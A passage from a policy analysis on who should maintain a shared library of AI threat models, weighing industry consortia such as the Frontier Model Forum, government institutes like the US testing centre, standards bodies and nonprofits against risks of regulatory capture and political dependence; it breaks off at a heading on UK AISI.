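Consultation on the text of the Code has ended, and a taskforce set up by the signatories and chaired by the AI Office is now working on applying it consistently. The companies' influence over a shared text can therefore grow after the public process closes. This would matter even more in a library, where most of the decisions would be revisions.

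### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report uses a narrower procedure. The report grew out of the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023. According to The Logic, governments there agreed to set up a scientific network, and British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had already proposed a global expert panel to report on the state of the science. Britain led twenty-eight countries and the EU in launching the report.

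The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report. About thirty governments, including China's, nominated members of an advisory panel for the first full edition, published in January 2025. The EU, the United Nations and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, also nominated members. The panel advises, but the independent experts who write the report decide its content. The report summarises research on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI and does not recommend policies.

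Most of the report's legitimacy comes from the quality of its science. Governments also get some representation by nominating the advisers, but it is limited because an adviser cannot block a finding. This limit protects the report from the political pressure that Jackson and colleagues describe at the IPCC. But a country whose adviser objects cannot stop publication, which some governments may find hard to accept when the report affects their own companies.

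In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues credit the report with achieving a lot in a short time, but note its narrow scope, limited set of stakeholders and short initial mandate. They also point out that AI's effects are harder to measure than those of climate change and more entangled in national rivalries. The United Nations was planning its own process when they wrote, and the General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create a scientific panel. With two international bodies describing AI's risks, governments can choose the one they prefer.

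Expert control suits a report that describes evidence and leaves decisions to others, and it could also work well for checking a library's evidence and estimates. It is much less suitable for setting severity cut-offs, because choosing a cut-off means judging how much of a risk other people should accept, which goes beyond describing the risk.

### Whose library would other countries accept?

On 9 November 2026, French president Emmanuel Macron convened a meeting of governments and companies that produced the Paris call for AI safety and security. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced AI and managing its risks. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), evaluations will pay particular attention to cyberattacks, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and to loss of control.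 The signatories will also publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository.

The results in a shared repository would be hard to compare without a library of threat models. The call also illustrates, in a small way, how the choice of threats varies with who takes part. It does not single out harmful manipulation, which the EU Code requires developers to assess. The EU sent no official representatives, as Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* notes, although three of the signing countries are EU members.

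NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) lists all the signatories as of the next day.

| Group | Signed |
|---|---|
| Countries | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |
| Civil society | AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero, SaferAI |

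The governments of the United States and China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, BetaKit reported. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone sent leaders to the meeting but are not on the list of signatories, and the US Treasury secretary also attended. Absence from the list is weak evidence of opposition, because the call remains open to new signatures and China does not appear among the countries that took part. Japan's prime minister supported closer exchanges on assessing risk but said countries could take different approaches to monitoring AI models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The French government's announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

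China does sign some international texts on AI. It joined dozens of countries in a statement at an earlier Paris summit, in February 2025, according to the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada. That time the United States and Britain refused. Britain objected that the statement lacked practical clarity and did not do enough on national security, according to NBC Los Angeles' *U.S. and Britain snub international AI accord in Paris*. The statement attracted wide support partly because it committed countries to general aims such as openness and inclusion. Agreeing on a library is much harder because it has to name attackers and set thresholds.

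The politics were no easier by late 2026. Six days after the Paris call, the United States and nine partners signed a separate pact to protect AI supply chains, with a proposed working group on AI security and resilience. *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (Anews, 2026) lists the ten, none of which had signed the Paris call, though it reports that the Netherlands was expected to join the pact. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman objected to "exclusive groupings." She was talking about a trade and security pact, but a library kept by the US government or a consortium of American companies would invite the same objection.

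We can only guess how Chinese developers would react to a shared library. They could gain a good deal from one, since Zhang found that MiniMax and DeepSeek have published no account of the attackers they worry about. They would probably find the library easier to use if Chinese experts could propose entries, challenge them and see the reasons for a rejection. The wording of entries would also matter. An entry that describes an attacker by skill, budget and equipment is useful in both Beijing and Washington, but one about "Chinese state hackers" would make the library the subject of a diplomatic dispute.

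Countries without frontier developers can suffer an attack without having any influence over the company whose AI model made it easier. Their circumstances may also differ from those the library's writers have in mind. If the water-utility entry assumes a plant with spare pumps and staff who can run it by hand, its damage estimate will be too low for a town that has neither. These countries need a way to correct the damage and baseline fields, which is a more practical demand than a seat at a summit. Existing bodies include a few of them. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists Kenya, but not China, among the ten founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes.

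### Which custodian has the best claim?

The four kinds of custodian start with different claims to legitimacy. The judgements below are about typical bodies of each kind, and a well-designed one could do better.

| Custodian | Say of those affected | Fairness of procedure | Quality of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry consortium | Very little, because the companies govern it | Fair among members; outsiders depend on their goodwill | Close to the evidence, but outsiders may doubt the motives behind the entries |
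| Government institute | Indirect, through elections, and only for its own citizens | Parliament and courts can review it, though secrecy gets in the way | Can test AI models and consult other parts of government |
| Standards body | National delegations, including some from countries without developers | Written consensus rules give objectors a hearing; companies can afford to send more people | Wide agreement, perhaps on vaguer entries |
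| Independent nonprofit | None, unless it creates a way for people to take part | Can be very open, but only by choice | Depends on its reputation for accuracy |

Within one country, a government institute has the best claim to decide which harms count and where to set severity cut-offs, because voters can remove the ministers responsible for it. That claim doesn't extend to other countries, because a British minister has no mandate from people in Kenya or China, however good the institute's science is.

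An international standards body looks more legitimate abroad, since many countries have a delegation. In practice, having a seat may matter less than having the staff to fill it. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) describes the European standards organisations as historically dominated by industry. It also objects to the AI Act's use of technical standards to protect fundamental rights, a task well beyond machine safety. The same objection would apply to having engineers on a standards committee decide how many days without water a region should tolerate.

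A nonprofit starts without a mandate, but it has the most freedom to design a fair procedure. It could reserve seats for affected countries, publish its reasons and let an outside panel hear appeals. It would still need developers and governments to recognise its decisions, and those that dislike an entry could object that nobody elected the people who wrote it.

An industry consortium has the weakest claim of the four. Its members can supply evidence that nobody else has, and they are likely to use the entries they agree on. But they would be choosing the threats that the public judges their own products against, and the people exposed to those threats would have no way to remove the members from that role.

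## Industry consortia and capture by the assessed firms

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is an industry consortium of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It has published joint papers on how these companies define dangerous abilities, and it runs a private channel through which they warn one another. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a second body to set standards for testing AI models. The main objection to letting either body maintain the library is the risk of capture by the firms being assessed.

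### What counts as capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because a government can do things for companies that they can't do for themselves, such as keeping out new competitors. A rule may be worth millions to a few companies while costing each citizen very little, so the companies have far more reason to fight for it than citizens have to oppose it. Stigler thought regulation usually ends up serving the industry it covers.

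Daniel Carpenter and David Moss (2013) set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They define capture as an industry repeatedly and intentionally moving regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture has to give an account of the public interest that others can dispute, and show that the policy moved away from it and that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused a good part of the shift. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, which makes a rule less useful but still better than nothing, from strong capture, where the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or replaced.

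This definition allows honest reliance on industry expertise. Suppose a developer tells the library's custodian that the water-utility entry overstates its AI agent's abilities, and provides logs of 200 failed attempts on a simulated network. If an outside tester gets the same result, lowering the estimate makes the entry more accurate, even though it also suits the developer. The custodian should be much more suspicious if the developer offers only a summary, withholds the runs in which the agent succeeded, and asks for the change a week before a release.

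A single edit can suit a company and still be right, so a long record of edits is better evidence of capture. If nearly all the changes companies request make the tests easier, and no company ever volunteers evidence against itself, the requests are less likely to reflect honest expertise.

Capture usually means that an industry influences someone else's decisions, but the members of a consortium like FMF already govern it. FMF could favour them without any lobbying or misconduct, because its staff do what the board asks.

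### How companies could bend a threat model

The table gives four ways to weaken the water-utility entry. Each comes with a reason that an honest expert might also give.

| Change | In the water-utility entry | Effect | Innocent reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out an actor | Drop the low-skilled group and keep only experienced hackers | Experienced hackers need less help, so the measured uplift shrinks | Low-skilled groups seldom attack utilities |
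| Raising the baseline | Assume that the group already has a rival company's AI agent | The new agent seems to add little | Attackers really can use the rival's agent |
| Narrowing the pathway | Count only attacks that begin in the utility's office network | Testers ignore other ways in | This route has the best evidence |
| Moving the severity cut-off | Count only disruptions of two weeks or more, when current agents could help cause ten days | Every current agent passes | Utilities can cope with shorter outages |

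Narrowing the pathway an entry describes can make the risk look much smaller. If the group can try three independent routes into the utility, each with a 10% chance of success, its overall chance is about 27%. An entry that describes only one route would put it at 10%. If the same defence could block all three routes, the true figure would be lower than 27%, but the entry would still understate the danger.

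The severity cut-off is harder to challenge because it is a value judgement. It is also the easiest to set to produce a desired result. A custodian could reduce the temptation to do this by fixing the cut-off before seeing any test results.

Stigler's theory also implies the opposite danger, that established companies will write demanding rules to burden their rivals. An entry might call for a trial with human participants before every release, which a company with billions of dollars in revenue could easily afford but a small one might not. Or it might assume that attackers can remove all of a model's safeguards. That assumption is most realistic for open-weight models, so it would burden the companies that release them. Both the trial and the assumption could be justified on safety grounds, so the burden on rivals doesn't show that they are unnecessary.

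A threat model can be too lenient and also shut out smaller competitors, since the test it calls for can be expensive to run and still easy to pass. Large developers would benefit most, because such a test would keep smaller firms out without delaying their own releases. A custodian that worried only about lenient entries could miss this combination.

### The case for a consortium

A company that discovers a flaw in its own safeguards has good reasons to keep quiet. Publishing the details would help attackers, and private deals with competitors can cause trouble under antitrust law. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers on a way to share such information despite these obstacles. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that in March 2025 all the member companies signed a voluntary agreement to exchange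 information about flaws in AI models, people trying to break into or tamper with them, and dangerous new abilities.

Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026, the members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks (techniques for getting around an AI model's safeguards) and better safety procedures. FMF had also used the agreement to write guidance on biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. A library would need this kind of evidence for its revisions. But outsiders can't verify the benefits from the update, which gives no count of the exchanges and no example of a safeguard that a company changed as a result.

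#### Agreeing on biological threats

FMF has also shown that competitors can agree on part of a threat model. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biosafety thresholds, all six members are concerned about an AI model that significantly helps people with little scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological weapon, compared with what they could do using other resources. The table below combines the brief's thresholds with the baselines in Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Both describe the companies' policies as of mid-2025.

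| Company | Less-skilled attacker | Expert or state attacker | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not a specialist | None listed | Other publicly available research and tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic scientific or technical background | Moderately resourced state programmes | Online resources available in 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | An attacker with few resources | None listed | None in the threshold |
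| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | None listed, though FMF left out some of Meta's scenarios | Existing tools, including other frontier models |
| Microsoft | A low-skilled attacker, at the highest risk level | An expert with a PhD, at all three levels | Current tools, including open-weight models |
| OpenAI | A novice with basic relevant training | An expert, at the highest risk level | Tools available in 2021 |

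The members fully agreed only on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled attackers. A library that adopted just this consensus would leave out the case of an expert using AI to create something new, which is one of the four changes in the earlier table. FMF did acknowledge that several members also watch for help to experts, and it gave an example of how such help might matter. It also said that "significant" has no agreed meaning and that the choice of baseline remains open.

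This looks more like the ordinary result of consensus than like capture. A consortium that publishes only what every member accepts will tend to publish the least demanding version. FMF's papers are therefore a good source of first drafts, but a poor guide to which attackers a library can safely leave out.

#### The baseline problem

The Frontier Model Forum also deserves credit for explaining a weakness in its own members' methods. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all use a baseline that rises as other tools improve. The Forum warns that this can lead to "risk creep," in which many small increases in risk add up to a large one without any single model crossing a threshold.

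Suppose attackers begin with a 10% chance of success, and a model crosses the threshold if it adds at least five percentage points. Five companies then release models one after another, and each model raises the chance by another four points. None of the models crosses the threshold, but the attackers' chance has tripled to 30%.

A fixed baseline avoids this but becomes unrealistic. It could also put a cautious company at a disadvantage if its competitors ignored the threshold. Several members' policies therefore let them relax some safeguards when a rival releases a similarly capable model without equivalent protections. OpenAI's policy, for example, allowed this only if the company confirmed that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully, announced the change, and kept its safeguards stronger than the rival's. This is a reasonable response to competition for a company,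 but a library releases no models, so it could keep both baselines in every entry and show how far they have diverged.

The same paper argues for limiting the policies to severe, large-scale risks, such as economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. The water-utility entry, which involves a few days of interrupted service in one region, would probably fall well short of that. FMF wrote these criteria for the companies' most exceptional safeguards, and it accepts that companies manage other risks elsewhere. But a consortium could apply the same criteria to a library out of habit, and the people served by that utility would have little chance to object. FMF itself says that deciding how much risk is acceptable requires public debate and input from a wide range of people.

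#### Rating jailbreaks

FMF's jailbreak rating framework comes closer to a shared technical standard. Security teams already use a common system, CVSS, to rate ordinary software flaws, and FMF wants a similar one for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, so that companies can judge severity the same way. The Tom's Hardware article *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* describes version 1.0, which scores each jailbreak from zero to three on four measures.

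| Measure | What it assesses |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | How much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do |
| Capability scope | How many different kinds of cyber task it opens up |
| Ease of deployment | How little skill and human effort it takes to use |
| Ease of discovery | How easily an attacker could find it |

The first two measures cover severity and the other two likelihood. Together, the four produce a rating from low to critical, and capability gain limits how low or high that rating can go. A score of zero means that companies should handle the jailbreak through their normal procedures, though it may still be harmful. FMF is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

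The framework uses a moving baseline, so the same jailbreak could score lower in 2028 than in 2026 because attackers have better alternatives by then. This makes sense for deciding which flaw to fix first. But using these scores in the library to decide whether an AI model is safe to release would bring back the risk creep that FMF warned about in 2025.

Tom's Hardware also found the framework strikingly similar to a system that Anthropic had proposed in July, though it could not confirm that Anthropic had influenced the draft. A member's good idea can reasonably become a shared standard. But FMF could easily show that it also listens to people outside its membership by publishing the comments from the current public comment period, along with its replies.

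### Who pays for FMF and who governs it

Member companies fund the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) through fees, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees its director, according to FMF's *Our mission*. FMF is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business associations, and says it does not lobby. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one from each company. Four of them have job titles in policy, public affairs or global affairs.

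FMF took in $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If the members paid equal shares in 2025, each contributed about half a million dollars. That is a trivial sum for any of them, but FMF would lose a sixth of its income if one left. This gives every member some leverage over an entry it dislikes, even if it never threatens to leave.

When the founding companies launched the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in 2023, they promised an advisory board with diverse backgrounds and perspectives, according to FMF's *Our purpose*. The annual report does not mention one. FMF consults outside biologists and other experts, but consultation does not give them a vote.

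Much of FMF's work is public, including its papers on thresholds. In testimony in June 2026, its director, Chris Meserole, distinguished this material from FMF's private channel for information about AI models' abilities, their vulnerabilities and the people trying to exploit them (Meserole 2026). The original agreement limited that channel to members, but FMF later announced plans to try it with other frontier developers. FMF has also proposed sorting the results of biological safety tests into those companies should publish, those they should show only to trusted experts, and those they should keep to themselves.

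There are good security reasons for most of this. But it is a problem for a library if the same companies supply the evidence, decide how secret it is, and govern the body that would use it. A reader outside FMF could not tell whether a company had withheld a test result because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

### The plan for a Standards Authority

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a new body to test frontier models before their release. TechCentral reports that the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI quickly welcomed the proposal. Part of its appeal was that companies would know in advance which tests they had to pass. A month before the proposal, the US government had placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models days after their launch, and Anthropic had to disable them worldwide for two weeks.

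Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, passing them could become a condition of release in the United States. The rules would cover foreign and open-weight models but exempt start-ups and academic systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in June for a federal agency with the power to block unsafe models.

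Hassabis took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as his model. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry funds to set and police rules for its own members. It can fine American brokerage firms or bar them from the business. But it answers to a public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must approve most of its rules and can inspect it or overturn its disciplinary decisions.

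| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | Reported plan, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government role | Oversight by the SEC | Backing from the US government | None |
| Funding | Brokerage firms | Mostly industry | Not announced |
| Board | Industry and public members | Majority of independent technical experts, plus industry, government and open-source representatives | Not announced |
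| Power over companies | Membership is compulsory for most brokers | Voluntary at first, possibly compulsory later | Not announced |

By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were going ahead with the plan without government oversight, according to unnamed sources cited in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the companies had wanted federal oversight, but that a draft White House executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set standards for testing models, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors.

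OpenAI had already confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body, but many details of the plan depend on anonymous sources. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) names Sriram Krishnan, a former White House AI adviser, and Arati Prabhakar, a former director of the White House science office, as people the companies had approached to lead it. The companies were also considering whether the body should test models itself. Some in the industry doubted that the US Commerce Department centre that already tests models had enough expertise or money.

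The companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The only report that it had already launched came from a news aggregator in October, which is too weak a source to treat the authority as more than a plan.

#### Why the missing regulator matters

FINRA's members can influence its rules, but the SEC decides whether to approve them. A small brokerage that thinks a rule is unfair can object to the SEC before it decides. A small AI developer would have no such protection under the September plan, and neither would the public if the three companies agreed on a threat model that was too lenient.

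The authority would also have trouble with companies that refused to take part. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US communications regulator, said that when compliance is voluntary, "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard." He pointed out that international bodies for banking and financial crime worked because countries or firms that ignored them faced penalties.

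Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to the companies' growing cooperation for a different reason. In a blog post on 13 September, he accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* quotes him as agreeing that AI needs guardrails, but his complaint was about who writes them, who can take part and whose interests they protect.

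Cohere competes with these companies, so it has its own reasons to oppose rules they write. Its published safety policy also focuses on different risks from theirs. A standard built around biological weapons might therefore be expensive for Cohere to meet while giving it little credit for its work on discriminatory outputs. Gomez has a stake in the matter, but he could still be right about the conflict of interest.

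The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar conflict in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). Makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, wanted to keep a plastic competitor out of a private association's electrical code, which many governments had adopted. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against a proposal to allow the plastic conduit, which lost 394 to 390. The Court held that the association's influence on public law did not protect the steel makers from antitrust liability.

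The case does not make private standards illegal, but it suggests that a standards authority would face less legal risk if it based its requirements on evidence and did not leave the decisions to competitors. Sharing warnings about jailbreaks seems fairly easy to defend, since it makes products safer without keeping anyone out of the market. Joint decisions about which models may be released, or which auditors are accepted, are riskier. Government supervision can reduce the legal risk in some industries, so the loss of federal oversight may have left the companies more legally exposed as well as less accountable.

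### How strong is the evidence of capture?

Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in the United States. Fifteen described agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, thirteen described advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that emphasised some goals at the expense of others.

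These channels match several of the jobs in maintaining a library. A company sets the agenda when it proposes entries, and manages information when it chooses which test results to submit. But the study relies on the opinions of a small group of experts, so it can show how influence might work, but not how often it changes a policy or whether the changes harm the public. It also gives more support to the fear that entries will be too lenient than to the fear that incumbents will make them too strict.

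*Nuclear Power Plants* (US Government Accountability Office, 2006), a review of American nuclear security, offers closer evidence because it concerns an actual threat model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) specifies the attackers that a nuclear power plant must be able to repel, including their numbers and weapons. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC's threat specialists recommended a more demanding specification, which the NRC adopted in revised form in 2003. The review compared the specialists' recommendations with the version the NRC adopted.

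The final version did require plants to prepare for a larger attack. It generally followed the specialists on the number of attackers but differed on some other important points. The staff had changed some of their recommendations after the nuclear industry objected to including certain weapons. NRC officials said the changes came from further analysis of intelligence. The auditors concluded that the process made the threat model appear to be based on what the industry thought reasonable and feasible to defend against, not on the threat itself.

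By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this evidence suggests capture but does not prove it. The specification moved in a direction the industry had requested, but the auditors did not establish that industry pressure caused the change. There is similar doubt about the EU Code of Practice, in which discrimination became an optional risk. Both changes served the companies' interests and were also defensible on technical grounds.

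The nuclear case also involved a government regulator with its own intelligence specialists and legal powers. If contact with industry could compromise confidence in that regulator's threat model, a consortium would need much stronger safeguards to earn the same confidence, although regulators also face pressure from politicians. The auditors recommended that the NRC separate the people who assess threats from those who collect the industry's comments, and that it adopt explicit criteria for its final decisions.

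There is no comparable evidence that FMF has distorted a threat model. Its papers discuss several weaknesses in its members' policies, which counts in its favour. But outsiders have no record of its internal drafts or disagreements, so they can't make the comparison the auditors made at the NRC.

### Possible safeguards

Supporters of an industry body can reply that its members need not control it. Under Hassabis's July proposal, independent technical experts would hold a majority on the board. This would be a clear improvement on FMF's current board, as long as the companies could not choose or dismiss those experts by themselves. The experts would also need staff who could run tests and question the companies' evidence, or their decisions would depend entirely on what the companies told them.

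Publishing dissents would be an easier safeguard. If a board member thought the water-utility entry should include a wider range of attackers, the custodian could print that view beside the approved version. Outsiders could then notice if the board kept overruling the same kind of objection. This works less well for restricted entries, because explaining the disagreement could reveal the dangerous details. For those, the custodian could still publish how many members disagreed and which field they disputed.

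A consortium could also pay outsiders to write the entries. The AI Safety Fund, a $12 million fund supported by four members of the Frontier Model Forum and several philanthropic donors, already pays for related work. One of its grants went to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, which wrote a test of 322 questions on practical problems in virology. The Forum took over direct management of the fund after the Meridian Institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. Outside authors can bring expertise that the companies lack, but a nonprofit that relies on developers for money may hesitate to offend them.

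Even a completely independent author would not solve the problem if the companies could quietly edit the result. The auditors proposed that the NRC separate authors from the people who receive the companies' objections, and this remedy fits a library well. A developer could still challenge an entry, but it would have to submit written evidence to someone other than the author. The custodian could then publish the author's original assumptions alongside the final ones and explain every difference.

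## Government institutes and dependence on the government of the day

A government institute sells no AI models, elected politicians answer for its work, and it can consult the security services. These are good reasons to let one maintain the library. But the same politicians control its budget, choose its leaders and can often stop it from publishing. Most of the evidence on how much this matters comes from UK AISI and the US centre, a small testing body in the Commerce Department that has had three names since 2023.

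### What a state can offer

American government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the results and set national safety standards. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) contrasts this with the testing of AI models, where companies cooperate voluntarily. The crash researchers don't sell cars, so they have little reason to make the tests easy. A government custodian of the library would likewise have no product whose release depended on the baseline in the water-utility entry.

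Public bodies also have to keep records that outsiders can request. When NIST, the standards agency that contains the US centre, asked for comments on draft guidance in 2025, it warned that it could release any comment under the Freedom of Information Act. A journalist could therefore find out what a developer had asked NIST to change, whereas nobody has a similar right to see the Frontier Model Forum's drafts.

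Companies also tend to cooperate with governments. Mullick (2026), in *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump's AI safety chief*, reports that the US centre tests models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, although no law requires the companies to take part. Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance*, summarise a workshop whose participants suggested that institutes could evaluate models, develop standards and coordinate outside groups. Maintaining a library would take many of the same skills.

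### What political dependence means

A custodian is politically dependent if the people in office can change, delay or suppress its judgements without a public procedure, by controlling its funding, its leadership or its permission to publish. It is dependent even if they have never used this power. An institute may go years without interference while its staff quietly avoid any entry that would annoy a minister.

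Political dependence differs from capture by firms because it lets a minister weaken an entry for the government's own reasons, such as having told voters that AI is safe, even if no company has asked for the change. The two can combine when a company persuades a minister to put pressure on the institute. Companies and the government can also disagree. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story published by Hindustan Times, reports that in June 2026 OpenAI urged the administration to preserve the US centre's power, just as White House officials were restricting it.

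But politicians should control some parts of the library. A British parliamentary committee proposed a sensible division of responsibilities in 2026, summarised in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, UK AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. The committee added that companies, the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and how to challenge them.

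Suppose a minister publishes an instruction that the library treat any loss of water lasting more than three days as severe. This is proper democratic direction, because the cut-off is a value judgement and voters know whom to blame for it. Now suppose an aide phones the institute before a trade summit and asks it to cut the AI agent's estimated chance of success from 30% to 15%. That estimate should rest on evidence, and nobody outside would know about the call. An institute that couldn't safely refuse would be politically dependent.

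### The US centre

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that he told it to focus on "demonstrable risks," such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to study the influence of adversaries' AI systems. Its new role also included representing American interests against burdensome foreign regulation. But FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* points out that its main work changed little. It continued to test models, make voluntary agreements with companies and develop guidance.

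The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name fits a presidential order of 29 September 2026 for the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

The phrase "demonstrable risks" matters more than the names. A threat model is often most useful before anyone has demonstrated the harm. A custodian that took the phrase literally would have trouble including loss of control over AI, or even an AI-assisted attack on a water utility if none had yet happened.

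#### What NIST AI 800-1 asks of threat models

In January 2025, the last month of the Biden administration, the centre published a second draft of its voluntary guidance on misuse, NIST AI 800-1. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) uses the term "threat profile" for something very close to a library entry. Before training a model, a developer would list the profiles that its expected abilities make relevant. Each would identify:

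- the attacker or attackers
- the chain of tasks that leads to the harm
- how the model's abilities bear on each task
- the harm that could result

The water-utility entry has all four. The guidance also treats two attackers with the same ability as separate cases, because a criminal group and a state might use automated vulnerability discovery differently. Developers would have to explain how they chose their profiles, why they thought the coverage was adequate, and how they would add new profiles.

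For each profile, the developer would estimate the likelihood and impact of the harm. The baseline includes existing AI models, so it is open to the same "risk creep" as those of Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. But the guidance would also have developers compare their past predictions with what happened after the release of similar models, a useful check that most published policies lack. If the water-utility entry predicted several attacks a year and none occurred, whoever wrote it would have to reconsider the estimate, or at least ask whether anyone had tried.

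The draft recommends that developers share threat profiles with other companies and the public to build "a joint knowledge base" and save resources, while limiting classified or highly sensitive details to a smaller audience. This is the basic idea of a shared library, but the draft does not specify who would maintain the knowledge base or how to resolve disagreements between profiles.

Politics may have contributed to the draft's slow progress. One of the three legal and policy documents behind it was a Biden executive order that Trump repealed within hours of taking office. The centre still took comments until 15 March 2025 (NIST, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*). An update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) still calls it a draft, and no final version seems to have followed.

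#### Money, directors and silence in 2026

Congress gives the centre $10 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million by adding half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. That is still a small budget for testing the world's most advanced AI models, but the centre has good people, including Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who leads its work on AI safety.

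Its leadership has been much less stable. In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns four days after he became director. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials acted after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic. A rule against hiring directors from the companies they will assess could protect against capture. But some officials told the Wall Street Journal that the removal stemmed from the administration's feud with Anthropic, which would mean Burns was punished for having worked there. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has since run the centre as acting director.

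In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the administration put a new executive order into effect. The centre continued to test models in private. Congress began asking about the halt in publication in August. In November, the Associated Press found that the centre was still not publishing its research.

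Some of this secrecy may have been justified, since a detailed assessment of a model's hacking skills could help attackers. The president also has democratic authority to set security policy. But the halt applied to all the assessments, not just the dangerous ones, and outsiders learned of it from unnamed sources. This looks more like political dependence than proper democratic direction. If the centre had been maintaining the library, developers might have kept testing against version 1.0 of the water-utility entry for months without knowing whether it was still accurate.

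The centre has also moved closer to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites an October report by The Information that three senior officials would move there and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. These accounts rely mostly on anonymous sources, and neither gives an example of the White House changing a test result. But an informal arrangement is hard for Congress or a court to examine, so outsiders would have little chance of discovering such a change.

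### UK AISI

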